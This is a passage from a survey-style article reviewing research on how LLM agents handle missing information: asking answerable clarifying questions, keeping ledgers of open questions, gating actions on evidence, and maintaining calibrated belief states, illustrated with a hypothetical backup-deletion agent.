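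GPT-5.2 also asked questions it didn't need to. On the tool tasks, it gained the same 32 points as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but less than half as much per question. A second language model judging the questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. This judge also found that models often combined several questions into one.

A sentence in the prompt can change how many questions an agent asks. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions over 300 runs and raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added only 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, compared with about 0.13 for each question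 to the busy user. This suggests that the model can drop many of its less useful questions when told that interruptions matter, although it did not calculate the value of each question and made less progress by asking fewer.

### Questions that users can answer

A question is useless if the person can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined whether models' questions about bug reports were answerable. They removed information from the reports and had models write clarifying questions before a separate coding agent attempted the repair. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

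Answerable questions tended to request something the user could see or copy, such as an error trace or the Python version, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run. By the same reasoning, the backup agent can usefully ask the employee whether she knows of a legal reason to keep the records. But it should look up which storage volumes the company's test environment uses, because she probably doesn't know.

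Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated which kinds of missing information mattered most to the repair. Error messages came first, although the estimates were too uncertain to establish a firm ranking. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were answerable, specific to the bug, not already answered in the report, and aimed at the information that seemed to matter most. On 250 shortened reports, the results were:

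| Source of questions | Repairs that passed all tests | Answerable questions | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 34% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 37% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 37% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the original report | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI's main improvement over GPT-5 is that it asked 41% fewer questions, since the two differed by only three repairs. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

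For each model, fewer than two in five of its questions were answerable. Real users might be able to answer more, because they could run the program again and copy a new error message, while the simulated user could only repeat what was in the original report. But the simulated user always had that report available and never forgot anything, so real users might also answer fewer.

### Finding the fact that is missing

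An agent may know that something is missing and still ask about the wrong thing. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this with problems that lack exactly one fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has left. The model should ask how many she started with. In general, let $y$ be the answer to the problem, $C$ its rules and $A$ the facts it gives. A fact $x$ is the right thing to ask about if

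$$C \land A \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Known}(y) \quad\text{and}\quad C \land A \land \mathrm{Known}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Known}(y)$$

In other words, the model can't work out $y$ from what it has, but could if it also knew $x$.

The models chose a question from a list. The best models chose correctly over 80% of the time on school mathematics, but only 40% to 50% of the time on logic puzzles and on planning problems in which they had to rearrange blocks without knowing exactly how the blocks were stacked. The planning lists averaged 46 options, so the planning scores were far better than chance, but still poor. Models often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the same problem with no information missing. On the planning problems, they rarely chose "not sure" when it was available.

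Li and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so the scores are out of date. However, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found a similar weakness in logic problems with several missing facts. Models mistook only 0.6% of the incomplete problems for complete ones, and they solved the problems when given all the missing facts. They had trouble working out how many facts were missing and, above all, which ones.

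This seems to conflict with the research agents' apparent lack of awareness, but the logic test offered a choice of how many facts were missing, which made the possibility of a gap obvious. The research agents had only received a query to answer. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a question. *MIRA-Math* (2026) therefore requires models to request the missing value in their own words, precisely enough for another model to supply it. All these puzzles are much shorter than a typical agent's task, so they can't show whether an agent that notices a gap still remembers it 50 steps later.

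### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A shopping agent may report low confidence because many shirts fit the description or because the user didn't mention a size, but only the missing size calls for a question. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the model separately score its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request is. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

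The experiment tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. Each agent's F1 score combined the share of its clarification requests that were justified with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked for clarification. Compared with giving only a confidence score, using the separate scores raised average F1 by 73% on the household tasks and also improved it on the shopping tasks.

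The absolute results are less impressive. Average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and about 0.46 on the shopping tasks, but since half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would have scored 0.67. F1 doesn't count the cases where an agent correctly proceeds without asking, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The agents chose correctly between asking and proceeding 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% of the time on shopping tasks, which is about what random guessing would achieve on the latter.

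The results also varied widely between models given the same prompt. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked clarifying questions on 83% of the incomplete requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11%. A threshold therefore needs to be tested on each model before use. On every benchmark, GPT-5.1 was also more confident in its actions than its success rate justified.

Agents may not ask at all if the prompt calls for an answer. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four open models planning problems in which the user had more goals than the request mentioned. The models could see the plan the user expected, which contained clues to the hidden goals. None asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the prompt told the models to name the user's goals and gave them a single turn to do so. When prompted to question a simulated user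 first, models identified the goals much better in some kinds of problem.

### Acting on unobserved facts

When the missing fact is about the environment, an agent can either look before it acts or assume an answer and see whether the plan works. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* compares these strategies. In its main test, an agent must reach a coin in a grid of nine rooms. It knows which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only from what it has seen, one unexplored room at a time. Another assumes a layout for the whole grid, plans a complete route to the coin, and makes a new plan when an action fails.

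The experiment ran each strategy in two ways. Either the model wrote the actions itself, or it described the rooms in PDDL, where any connection left out counts as absent, and a classical planner found the route. Some of the agents that assumed a layout also received statistics, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. Averaged over three models and 100 problems, the results were roughly:

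| Who finds the route | Strategy | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Use observed facts only | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| The model | Assume a layout | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| The model | Assume a layout, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A classical planner | Use observed facts only | 91% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| A classical planner | Assume a layout | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
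| A classical planner | Assume a layout, with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The strategies solved about the same number of problems, but assuming a layout led to many more failed attempts. Assuming a layout took about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious strategy with statistics, but only slightly fewer without them.

That saving is a best case. The statistics were exactly right because they came from the test problems themselves, and the cautious agents didn't receive them. A cautious agent could have used them to decide which room to explore first, which might have saved calls without committing it to an unseen route.

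The models also treated likely connections nearly as facts, often writing them into the PDDL description without having observed them. This was partly because the description could not express a probability such as 86%, so the model had to include the connection or leave it out. Including the likeliest connections is a reasonable way to guess a layout. More worryingly, Gemini 3 Flash contradicted known facts more often when it had the statistics, up from 0.47 to 0.79 times per problem. In some cases it added a likely connection that it had already observed to be absent.

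The prompts specified which strategy the agents should use, so the experiment shows what each strategy achieves when a model follows it, not what the agents would do by default. The cautious strategy wasn't always safer. In a simulated household, agents that used a classical planner had more failed attempts when they relied only on observed facts than when they made assumptions.

Mistakes in these simulators did little harm. If an agent tried to go through a door that didn't exist, it got an error message and stayed where it was. In about a fifth of the planning rounds in which agents assumed a layout, a move worked but led to a different room than planned. The error nearly always showed up soon afterward, when another action in the same plan failed. The backup agent wouldn't get such a warning, because a delete command succeeds whether or not another copy exists.

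The same difference limits a compromise the experiment also tried, in which the agent starts by making assumptions and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. When the model found the route itself, this reduced failed attempts and needed almost as few calls as making assumptions throughout. The compromise suits a task like finding a coin, where a failure only uses up an attempt, but the agent becomes cautious too late if its first failure deletes the only copy of the customer records.

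## Language-model agents that keep a written list of open questions

One way to keep an agent from guessing is to have it write down its open questions and consult the list before each step. Some dialogue systems did this long before LLM agents. *Issues Under Negotiation* (Larsson, 2002) describes such a list for GoDiS, an experimental program that could act as a travel agent. Each entry paired a question with the answers proposed so far. If a customer wanted to fly to Paris and the program found two flights, it added both to the entry for "Which flight does the user want?" The entry stayed open until the customer chose one.

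Larsson distinguished between accepting a proposal as one of the options and accepting it as the answer. Who can accept a proposal as the answer depends on "decision rights". A customer can choose a flight alone, but two people buying furniture together both have to agree.

*Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* (Maraev, Berman and Larsson, 2025) pairs a simpler version of this list with a language model. The model describes the task in advance, including what the program must find out before it can look up a lecture room. During the conversation, fixed rules add questions to the list and remove them. The design has not yet been evaluated empirically.

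### Facts, hypotheses and questions

SLEUTH, which Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, introduced, leaves the whole list to the model. It consists mainly of instructions for answering questions that take several searches. After every tool call, the model writes out its complete working memory, which has three parts:

| Part | What an entry contains | Backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed facts | A statement and its source | The backup is five years old (file listing) |
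| Active hypotheses | A possible answer, a confidence level, and the facts for and against it | The backup is a spare copy; medium confidence |
| Open questions | A question, a proposed search and a priority | Does server A hold the same records? Scan server A; high priority |

The model updates the memory in a fixed order. It adds any new facts, then raises or lowers its confidence in each hypothesis and adds new hypotheses if the facts suggest them. Next it removes the questions it has answered and adds those whose answers would most change the ranking of the hypotheses. Finally, it runs the search attached to the top question. If no questions remain and it is highly confident in a hypothesis, it gives its answer.

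One test question was who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state that the performer of the album *Mingus Plays Piano* comes from. SLEUTH split this into four questions on its first turn. By turn 6 it had recorded the performer (Charles Mingus), the state (Arizona) and the city (Phoenix), and on turn 11 it correctly answered Mario Andretti. Liu compared it with ReAct, a standard design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls but keeps no separate record. Like SLEUTH, the ReAct agent retrieved every paragraph it needed. It found the performer and the state by turn 3, but later searched for Mingus's biography again and ran out of turns at 20.

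Liu tested several versions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 405 "four-hop" questions, which require four linked facts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters.

| What the agent writes down | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing separate (ReAct) | 42.0% |
| Free-form notes | 41.7% |
| Facts | 49.9% |
| Facts and questions | 47.7% |
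| Facts and hypotheses | 48.9% |
| Facts, hypotheses and questions | 53.1% |

The list of facts accounts for most of the improvement. Free-form notes didn't help, so giving the agent somewhere to write is not enough.

The versions with facts also had a rule to copy the answer word for word from the list, which helps when the test scores exact wording. On easier two-hop questions, ReAct put the right answer inside a longer phrase 13.3% of the time and SLEUTH 8.1%. That difference could explain almost half of SLEUTH's 11.9-point lead on those questions. On four-hop questions, both systems did this 4.4% of the time, so the rule probably explains little of the lead in the table.

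### Why questions alone did not help

Adding only open questions to the list of facts lowered the score on all five test sets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The largest drop, on the four-hop set, amounts to about nine of 405 test questions. The added questions probably didn't help, and they may have done slight harm.

Liu's explanation is that open questions need competing hypotheses. Following the logic of value of information, SLEUTH is supposed to rank a question by how much its answer would change the ranking of the hypotheses, so without hypotheses it has no basis for setting priorities. The backup agent might not know which server is the oldest or whether server A holds the same records, but only the second question bears on whether the backup is a spare copy.

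The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't check whether agents without hypotheses gave the wrong questions priority. Another possible reason is that the lists were very short. In the longer four-hop runs, the full version of SLEUTH had an average of about 1.5 open questions early on and 1.1 later, and an agent with only one open question has nothing to prioritize. The order of the searches was also largely fixed, since an agent can't look up a state's largest city before identifying the state. A task like the backup agent's, whose three questions don't depend on one another, would be a better test of what a list of questions can do.

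### Keeping to the format

Liu also tried SLEUTH with GLM-5, a model from a different developer. Given the same instructions as Claude Sonnet, GLM-5 followed the format on only about 15% of turns. It scored 29.9% on the four-hop questions with a list that it rarely updated, compared with 37.8% as a plain ReAct agent without a list.

Liu then made the format clearer in the prompt and had the harness reject any reply without the required sections. After these changes, GLM-5 followed the format on about 99% of turns, and its score rose to 48.9%, higher than Claude Sonnet's score without a list.

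The new prompt alone had raised adherence to about 90%, and the harness accounted for the rest of the increase. There is no separate score for the new prompt, so the 19-point gain can't be credited to enforcement alone. Rejected replies also didn't count towards the 20-turn limit, but there were only 1.2 of them per run on average. A bigger limitation is that a format check can confirm that a reply contains a list of questions, but not that the list is complete or that the agent was right to cross a question off.

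Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested enforcement of the record's content. Their agent ran a simulated purchasing project in which a user requested steps out of order, cancelled one and sometimes mentioned finished work again. It had to carry out each valid request exactly once. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning, on projects with ten steps:

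| What the agent receives | Projects completed without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% |
| An instruction about the current request, e.g. "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses invalid actions | 98% |

The agent succeeded 70% of the time when it kept its own unchecked ledger and 55% of the time with the accurate checklist. This somewhat supports SLEUTH's rule that the model must rewrite its memory every turn. With extended reasoning, the four versions in the table differed much less, with success rates from 80% to 95%.

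A gate becomes less reliable when its record contains errors. When Zhang, Kweon and Han added slightly less than one error per project, on average, to the gate's record, success fell from 98% to 72%. Another benchmark required the agent to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due, and a gate that enforced a model's judgment of what was due reduced a smaller agent's score from 63% to 55%. In the backup agent's case, a gate could reliably block deletion until the employee has replied, but blocking it until her reply settles the question would require a judgment that could be wrong.

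### Failing to stop

SLEUTH often failed to give an answer. Without a prompt to commit to one, 24.7% of its four-hop runs reached the turn limit, compared with 17.8% for ReAct. In 92% of those SLEUTH runs, the agent had already retrieved text containing the answer. Liu suggests that the confidence levels contribute to this because nothing defines how much evidence is enough, so the agent keeps looking for more.

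SLEUTH therefore sends the agent a message at turn 14 to stop searching and answer from what it has, if it has recorded at least two facts. This reduced timeouts to 11.1% and raised the score from 49.1% to 53.1%. The same message barely changed ReAct's score, which went from 42.0% to 42.2%.

However, an agent may have retrieved the answer without knowing it. The nudge led to about 55 more answers but a net gain of only about 16 correct ones. The test also gave no credit for leaving a question unanswered, so an agent about to run out of time lost nothing by guessing. A similar nudge could be disastrous if the backup agent took "commit now" as a reason to delete the file.

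Liu found that having the agent stop when it had no open questions left worked worse than having no special stopping rule. The agent divided the problem into sub-questions at the start and answered once it had resolved them all, and it scored 47.2%. According to Liu, the initial list could miss a sub-question, and the agent could mark one as resolved on weak evidence. Holding back the nudge until the list was empty didn't work either, because each answer usually raised another question, so the agent almost never received the nudge.

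Agents can also keep searching when they recognise that searching is useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents two-hop questions and a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs about unrelated topics. When the tool failed completely, the models judged its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

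Instructions affected when the agents stopped but seldom made them base that decision on the evidence. With a stated limit of eight actions, the smaller models tended to answer on the eighth, or on the sixteenth when the limit was doubled. When a written rule told the models to answer after five useless results, they followed it only partly or not at all. Once the harness enforced that rule by allowing no action except answering, every model did better with the failed tool. Several smaller models scored as well or better overall when they were only told the limit, so the clearest benefit of enforcement is preventing pointless searches.

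Other agents stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from the SeekBench study that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) therefore leaves the decision to stop to a program that compares the evidence with a list of requirements. If a requirement is not met, the program returns it as the next thing to search for.

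### A ledger the planner cannot edit

*Omni-Decision* also uses a program to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Before any tool runs, the planner turns the user's question into a list of evidence needs and marks each one as blocking or supplementary. At every step, it reads the ledger that tracks these needs and chooses a tool. A critic then compares the result with the list and judges whether each need is unfilled, partly filled, filled or impossible to fill. An ordinary program called the reducer records the verdict in the ledger under fixed rules. Only the reducer can write to the ledger, so the planner can't end the task early by crossing off a need itself.

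The ledger is ready for an answer when

$$\mathrm{ready}(S_t) = (U_t^b = \varnothing) \land \mathrm{complete}(F_t) \land (C_t = \varnothing)$$

No blocking need is open ($U_t^b$), every slot for a fact or calculation is filled ($F_t$), and no conflict is unresolved ($C_t$).

In one run, the system had to work out the age difference between two actors on the day a film was released. The video gave the release date only as November 2010, while web searches returned exact dates. The critic recorded a conflict, which blocked the answer. After rechecking the video, the critic classified a month and an exact date as compatible and cleared the conflict.

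On OmniGAIA, a set of 360 questions involving video, audio, images and the web, *Omni-Decision* scored 81.4%, using GPT-5.2 as planner and critic and Gemini-3.1-Pro to interpret the media. Gemini-3.1-Pro answering directly scored 79.4% and cost about \$2.80 per question, compared with \$1.20 for *Omni-Decision*. The difference is only seven questions, although Gemini may have had an unfair advantage, because its search traces suggested that it had found the benchmark's data online. On WorldSense, a test of long videos, the two scored 65.0% and 65.5%.

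A more informative comparison varied what the planner could read. Accuracy on OmniGAIA fell from 81.4% with the ledger to 68.3% with a rolling prose summary and 60.3% with the full history of tool results. The summary version kept the same critic and stopping rules, and its summary was limited to the length of the ledger's text, so the 13-point difference is good evidence that a structured record helps the planner. The full-history version also lacked the readiness check, which may explain part of its larger loss. Neither comparison tests the list of needs separately from the recorded facts, which produced most of the gain in SLEUTH.

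Liu argues that how an agent organises its reasoning can matter more than how well it reasons, but the results for *Omni-Decision* suggest a limit to this. When the much weaker Qwen3-Omni-30B replaced GPT-5.2 as the planner, accuracy fell to 14.7% even with the ledger. The weaker planners mostly failed by giving up or trying to finish while needs were still open.

An audit of all 360 runs found that the system closed an average of 66.2% of the needs in runs with correct answers and 32.8% in runs with wrong ones. Question difficulty may explain this difference, since harder questions may make the system less likely both to close needs and to answer correctly.

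Correct runs left a third of their needs open despite the strict formula, partly because supplementary needs don't block an answer. Another reason is that the critic can mark a need as impossible to fill after repeated failures, which removes it from the open list. The system can also return a "forced" answer if the checks block it too many times. In one case it could not read a station name in an image but still gave an incorrect estimate of 4.8 kilometres for the distance to the station.

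The instructions for checking the final answer also favour guessing. The critic must block refusals and answers that don't commit to a value, but it can accept approximate answers. This makes sense on a benchmark, but the backup agent would need the opposite rule. If the employee doesn't reply about retention, the question may be impossible to answer for now, and it should still block the deletion.

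### Premises that need commitment

Many decisions have no answer key against which a critic could check them. Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, propose a record for such cases that an AI assistant shares with a human expert. They worry that assistants tend to agree with people and build unstated assumptions into their advice. Their record consists of premises, which are claims that justify an action, and each has one of four statuses:

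| Status | Meaning | "Another copy of the records exists" |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone has proposed the premise but not yet established it | The agent assumes it from the inventory |
| Contested | Evidence or a person has challenged it | A second inventory lists no copy |
| Committed | The evidence meets the expert's standard | A scan finds the copy, and it opens |
| Rejected | The expert and assistant no longer rely on it | A complete scan finds nothing |

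The assistant may take a consequential action only if every premise the action depends on is committed, or if the expert overrides the rule and the system logs the risk. In Jain and colleagues' main example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on to harder material because he got 85% on practice drills. The plan depends on the premise that drill scores show understanding. When the student can't explain why forces are equal and opposite, the premise becomes contested. The assistant then suggests asking him to explain the idea and apply it to a new situation, and the teacher decides what to do with the result.

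How the expert and assistant resolve a problem with a premise depends on its type. They reconsider a goal, investigate a belief about cause and effect, and negotiate a rule about evidence. This distinction would help the backup agent when a job log shows success but the employee doesn't trust the log. Rereading the log can't settle whether it is good enough evidence, so the agent has to agree with her on a test.

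Nobody has tested the proposal. Jain and colleagues illustrate it with the teaching example and list testable predictions, such as faster decisions of the same quality and fewer recommendations that people wrongly accept. The rule would work only if someone had recorded each important premise and linked it to the right action.

### Who may open and close an entry

| Design | Who opens an entry | Who closes it | What an open entry prevents |
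|---|---|---|---|
| SLEUTH | The agent, at any time | The agent | Nothing, because the agent can still answer |
| *Omni-Decision* | The planner, at the start | The critic decides and the reducer records it | An answer, if the need is blocking and the system hasn't used up its attempts |
| Jain and colleagues' proposal | The assistant or the expert | The software, if the evidence meets the expert's standard | A consequential action, unless the expert overrides |

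SLEUTH gives its agent the most freedom to add questions. If a scan turned up an unexpected key file, the agent could add a question about it on the next turn. *Beyond Memory* (2026) also describes a record that the agent updates as it works, which includes what it still needs to learn. In *Omni-Decision*, the critic can redirect a need or add a dependency between needs, but its reply has no field for a new need, so an unknown discovered partway through could be hard to record.

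SLEUTH is weaker at closing questions, because nothing else checks the agent's decision and the agent never withdraws a confirmed fact. One test question involved the city where someone went to work during the California gold rush. The agent correctly recorded that Samuel Brannan had worked in San Francisco, and then looked for neighbouring cities. It never considered Sacramento, the city the question was about.

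An independent critic should catch some of these mistakes, but the experiments in *Omni-Decision* don't show how many because none of them removed only the critic. The critic was also the same model as the planner, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

For the backup agent, anyone should be able to open a question, including the employee and the scanning program, because an unnecessary entry does little harm. Who can close it should depend on the question. The scanning program can close the question about other copies once it has found another copy and opened it. The agent can propose seven years as the retention period, but only the employee or the legal department can accept that answer.

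## Giving language-model agents an explicit belief state

Several recent designs give an LLM agent a belief state rather than just a written list of questions. In some, ordinary software calculates the belief state. In others, a language model writes it, which makes it easier to extend but harder to trust.

### A filter outside the language model

*Belief-State Engine* addresses a weakness of agents that reread their own log. In the Tiger problem, the growl sequences "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" justify the same belief, but a language model receives two different texts and may respond to them differently. The paper proposes withholding the log from the model and having a separate program, the engine, perform the Bayesian update after each action. The language model has no memory of earlier turns and chooses each action using only a fixed description of the task and the current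 probabilities, such as 0.85 for a tiger on the left and 0.15 for one on the right.

The main test ran GPT-4o on 40 games of the Tiger problem. Every game began with one growl and ended when the agent opened a door. One version of the agent saw only the latest growl. Another was also supposed to keep a belief state in ordinary language and update it each turn.

| What the language model received | Opened the right door | Average number of listens | Average return |
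|---|---|---|---|
| The latest growl | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| The latest growl and its own written belief | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| The engine's probabilities | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | +3.1 |

Opening a door after one growl returns −6.5 on average, and the first two versions did this in every game. With the engine's probabilities, the agent usually listened again first. But its advantage amounts to six games, and a second run with the same settings opened the right door in only 21 of 25 games, for an average return of −9.2.

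The comparison with written beliefs is also weak. The agent that wrote down its beliefs opened a door in its first reply every time, so it never had an earlier belief to update. Its recorded belief was always 50–50, which is also the value the evaluation enters when it can't read a belief. The test shows that GPT-4o guessed when it could have listened, but it doesn't show that words are a poor way to store evidence. The budget also didn't cover testing an agent that reads its full log, which is the design the engine is meant to replace.

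Two further runs each omitted one of the update's two steps. Without the correction step, the belief stayed at 50–50, and in 23 of 25 games the agent listened until it ran out of turns. Removing the prediction step made little difference because listening never moves the tiger.

In a larger problem, the agent attacked a network of six machines without knowing which were vulnerable. It could scan a machine first, but scans were sometimes wrong. The average return was −2.8 with the engine and +7.9 with a written belief, but the margins of error overlapped heavily. The engine's beliefs were also less accurate than the written ones, possibly because the engine treated only scans as evidence. A successful attack also proves that a machine was vulnerable. The prompt listed the machines the agent had already broken into, so a language model could use this evidence when it wrote its belief.

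### What the engine's guarantee covers

*Belief-State Engine* proves that if the language model sees only the belief, any two histories that lead to the same belief give each action the same probability. This rules out one kind of inconsistency, but an agent that always opened the left door would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't ensure good choices, as the paper acknowledges.

The Tiger test contains a milder example. The prompt tells the language model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward, so after two growls on the left it should open the right door, which is worth 6.7 on average. Because opening a door ends the game, the agent would do slightly better to keep listening until one side leads by three growls, which is worth about 7.2 even with the experiment's 5% discount per step.

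The guarantee also depends on a correct model of the environment. The engine flags any observation that is impossible under its model, so that a person can check the model. But this wouldn't catch the case of two tigers, because a growl from either side is always possible. For the backup agent, someone would have to specify in advance how often a scan misses a copy and how often a copying job fails. A company might estimate these numbers from old logs, but it is unlikely to have such numbers for every question an agent may face.

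### A belief the agent can query

The engine sends its belief to the language model on every turn. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent decide when to request the belief. They tested this on three text games. In one of them, ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it in the bin, and has to search cupboards and drawers for what it needs.

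Kumar and colleagues built the belief state by hand. It starts with equal probabilities for all the places where the game might put the object, and the software updates them as the agent searches. The agent can ask "where is the egg" without using a turn, and gets back the most likely places with their probabilities.

One experiment compared agents that got a list of the remaining places an object could be with agents that had only a full record of what they had seen. When an agent in the second group asked about an object it hadn't found, the software replied only that it hadn't seen the object yet. The agents with the list consistently did better, with two different language models and on two of the games. A record of an open question is therefore more useful if it includes the possible answers.

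Part of this gain, however, comes from the game's own rules about where objects can be, which the list uses but the memory version never saw. In one task, the egg was already in the bin, but an agent without the belief used up its turns searching shelves, drawers and stove burners, including places where the game never puts an egg. A fairer comparison would have added the placement rules to the memory, since an agent could then work out where the object might still be.

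The other experiment tested whether adding probabilities to the list helps the agent. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than others. One agent got the places with their probabilities, and another got the same places in random order without them. Both solved about the same share of tasks by the end, but the agent with probabilities solved them sooner. With ten possible places and the distribution used in the experiment, the most likely place has a probability of about 0.42. An agent that searches in order of probability looks in 2.9 places on average, compared with 5.5 if it searches at random.

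The benefit was smaller when the task was easy for the language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved nearly all of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (a game of simple experiments) without an explicit belief state, and adding one made it only slightly quicker. A capable model can probably keep track of a few cupboards by itself. Sonnet gained much more on BabyAI, where the agent has to navigate a grid with a limited field of view.

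### Claims with degrees of certainty

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trained a language model to write the belief. It reads the goal, its previous belief and the latest observation, and writes a list of short claims. Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. For the backup agent, the list might include:

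- It is *confirmed* that the backup is five years old.
- It is *probable* that server A holds another copy.
- The retention period is *unknown*.

The last claim is effectively an open question, but with no record of which steps depend on the answer or who could supply it. A second language model, the policy, chooses an action based on the goal, the list and the latest observation. Its input excludes the full log, so it stays about the same length throughout the game.

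Singh and colleagues trained both models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The policy earns 1 if the agent completes the game and 0 otherwise. The reward for a belief is

$$R = \text{format} \times \tfrac{1}{4}(\text{tracking} + \text{correctness} + \text{diversity} + \text{success})$$

- *Format* is zero if the belief breaks the required structure, which cancels the other rewards.
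- *Tracking* is the share of new facts that the belief includes, multiplied by the share of its claims that the latest observation hasn't made out of date.
- *Correctness* is the share of claims that match the true state of the game, with half credit for a true fact with the wrong label.
- *Diversity* is highest when all seven labels appear equally often.
- *Success* is positive only if the agent goes on to complete the game.

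The diversity reward discourages the model from labelling everything "confirmed", but it also rewards doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. An agent that knew every relevant fact, and labelled its claims accordingly, would score zero for diversity. A larger language model judges correctness by comparing the claims with the true state, which is available in a game but not from a company's servers, so training a backup agent this way would probably require a simulated company.

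The agents trained on one type of text game, Quest, and then played that type and two others. The figures are the average percentage of games completed.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Belief model frozen while the policy trains | 51.3 | 56.7 |
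| Frozen model that writes a plain summary | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| No belief, but trained to act from the log | 58.3 | 74.0 |

The full system beat the trained agent without a belief by 14.5 points with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger one. On Cooking, one of the three games, the larger model completed 69.0% with a belief and 75.5% without one. The full system also runs two language models, while the simpler agent runs one.

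With both belief models frozen, labelled claims beat a plain summary by about 12 points. Training the belief model together with the policy then added more than 20. Using seven labels instead of two added 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger one, so labelling claims only "open" or "closed" seems to omit information that the policy can use. Dropping the two belief-quality rewards that need a judge lowered the larger model's average to 75.3% but raised its score on Cooking from 69% to 82%.

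### Are the stated beliefs accurate?

A belief is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, so that about 70% of the claims with a probability of 0.7 are true. The *Brier score* is a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and giving every claim 50% scores 0.25. To score their labels, Singh and colleagues counted "confirmed" as 1, "probable" as 0.75, "possible" as 0.5, "doubtful" as 0.25 and "unknown" as 0.

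The score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%. The beliefs improved as evidence came in, but by this measure they were still less accurate than assigning every claim a probability of 50%.

Much of the problem comes from counting "unknown" as a probability of 0, which is the closed-world assumption again. The judge found that 68% of the "unknown" claims were true in the early steps and 54% in the late ones. Each true one adds the maximum Brier penalty of 1, so the early claims average 0.68, compared with 0.25 if "unknown" counted as 50%. "Confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time and average 0.05 or less. Some of the fall from 0.40 to 0.28 may therefore come from agents using "unknown" less often, not from judging individual claims better. "The retention period is unknown" doesn't assert any particular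 period, so it would make more sense to leave such entries out of the Brier score and check separately whether the agent was right to keep the question open.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models can do the updating themselves. They first checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, it should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together always return 1. They also had models identify fictional proteins from a series of measurements and compared the stated probabilities with the exact ones. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over ten or more measurements. When they could also run code, they came close to the right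 answer even in problems with no exact formula.

This weakens the case for an engine that only does the arithmetic, at least with models newer than GPT-4o. The need for good inputs remains, because the protein task supplied the possible classes and their starting probabilities. Accuracy may also depend on task length. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs about an opponent followed Bayesian updating less closely as the interaction went on.

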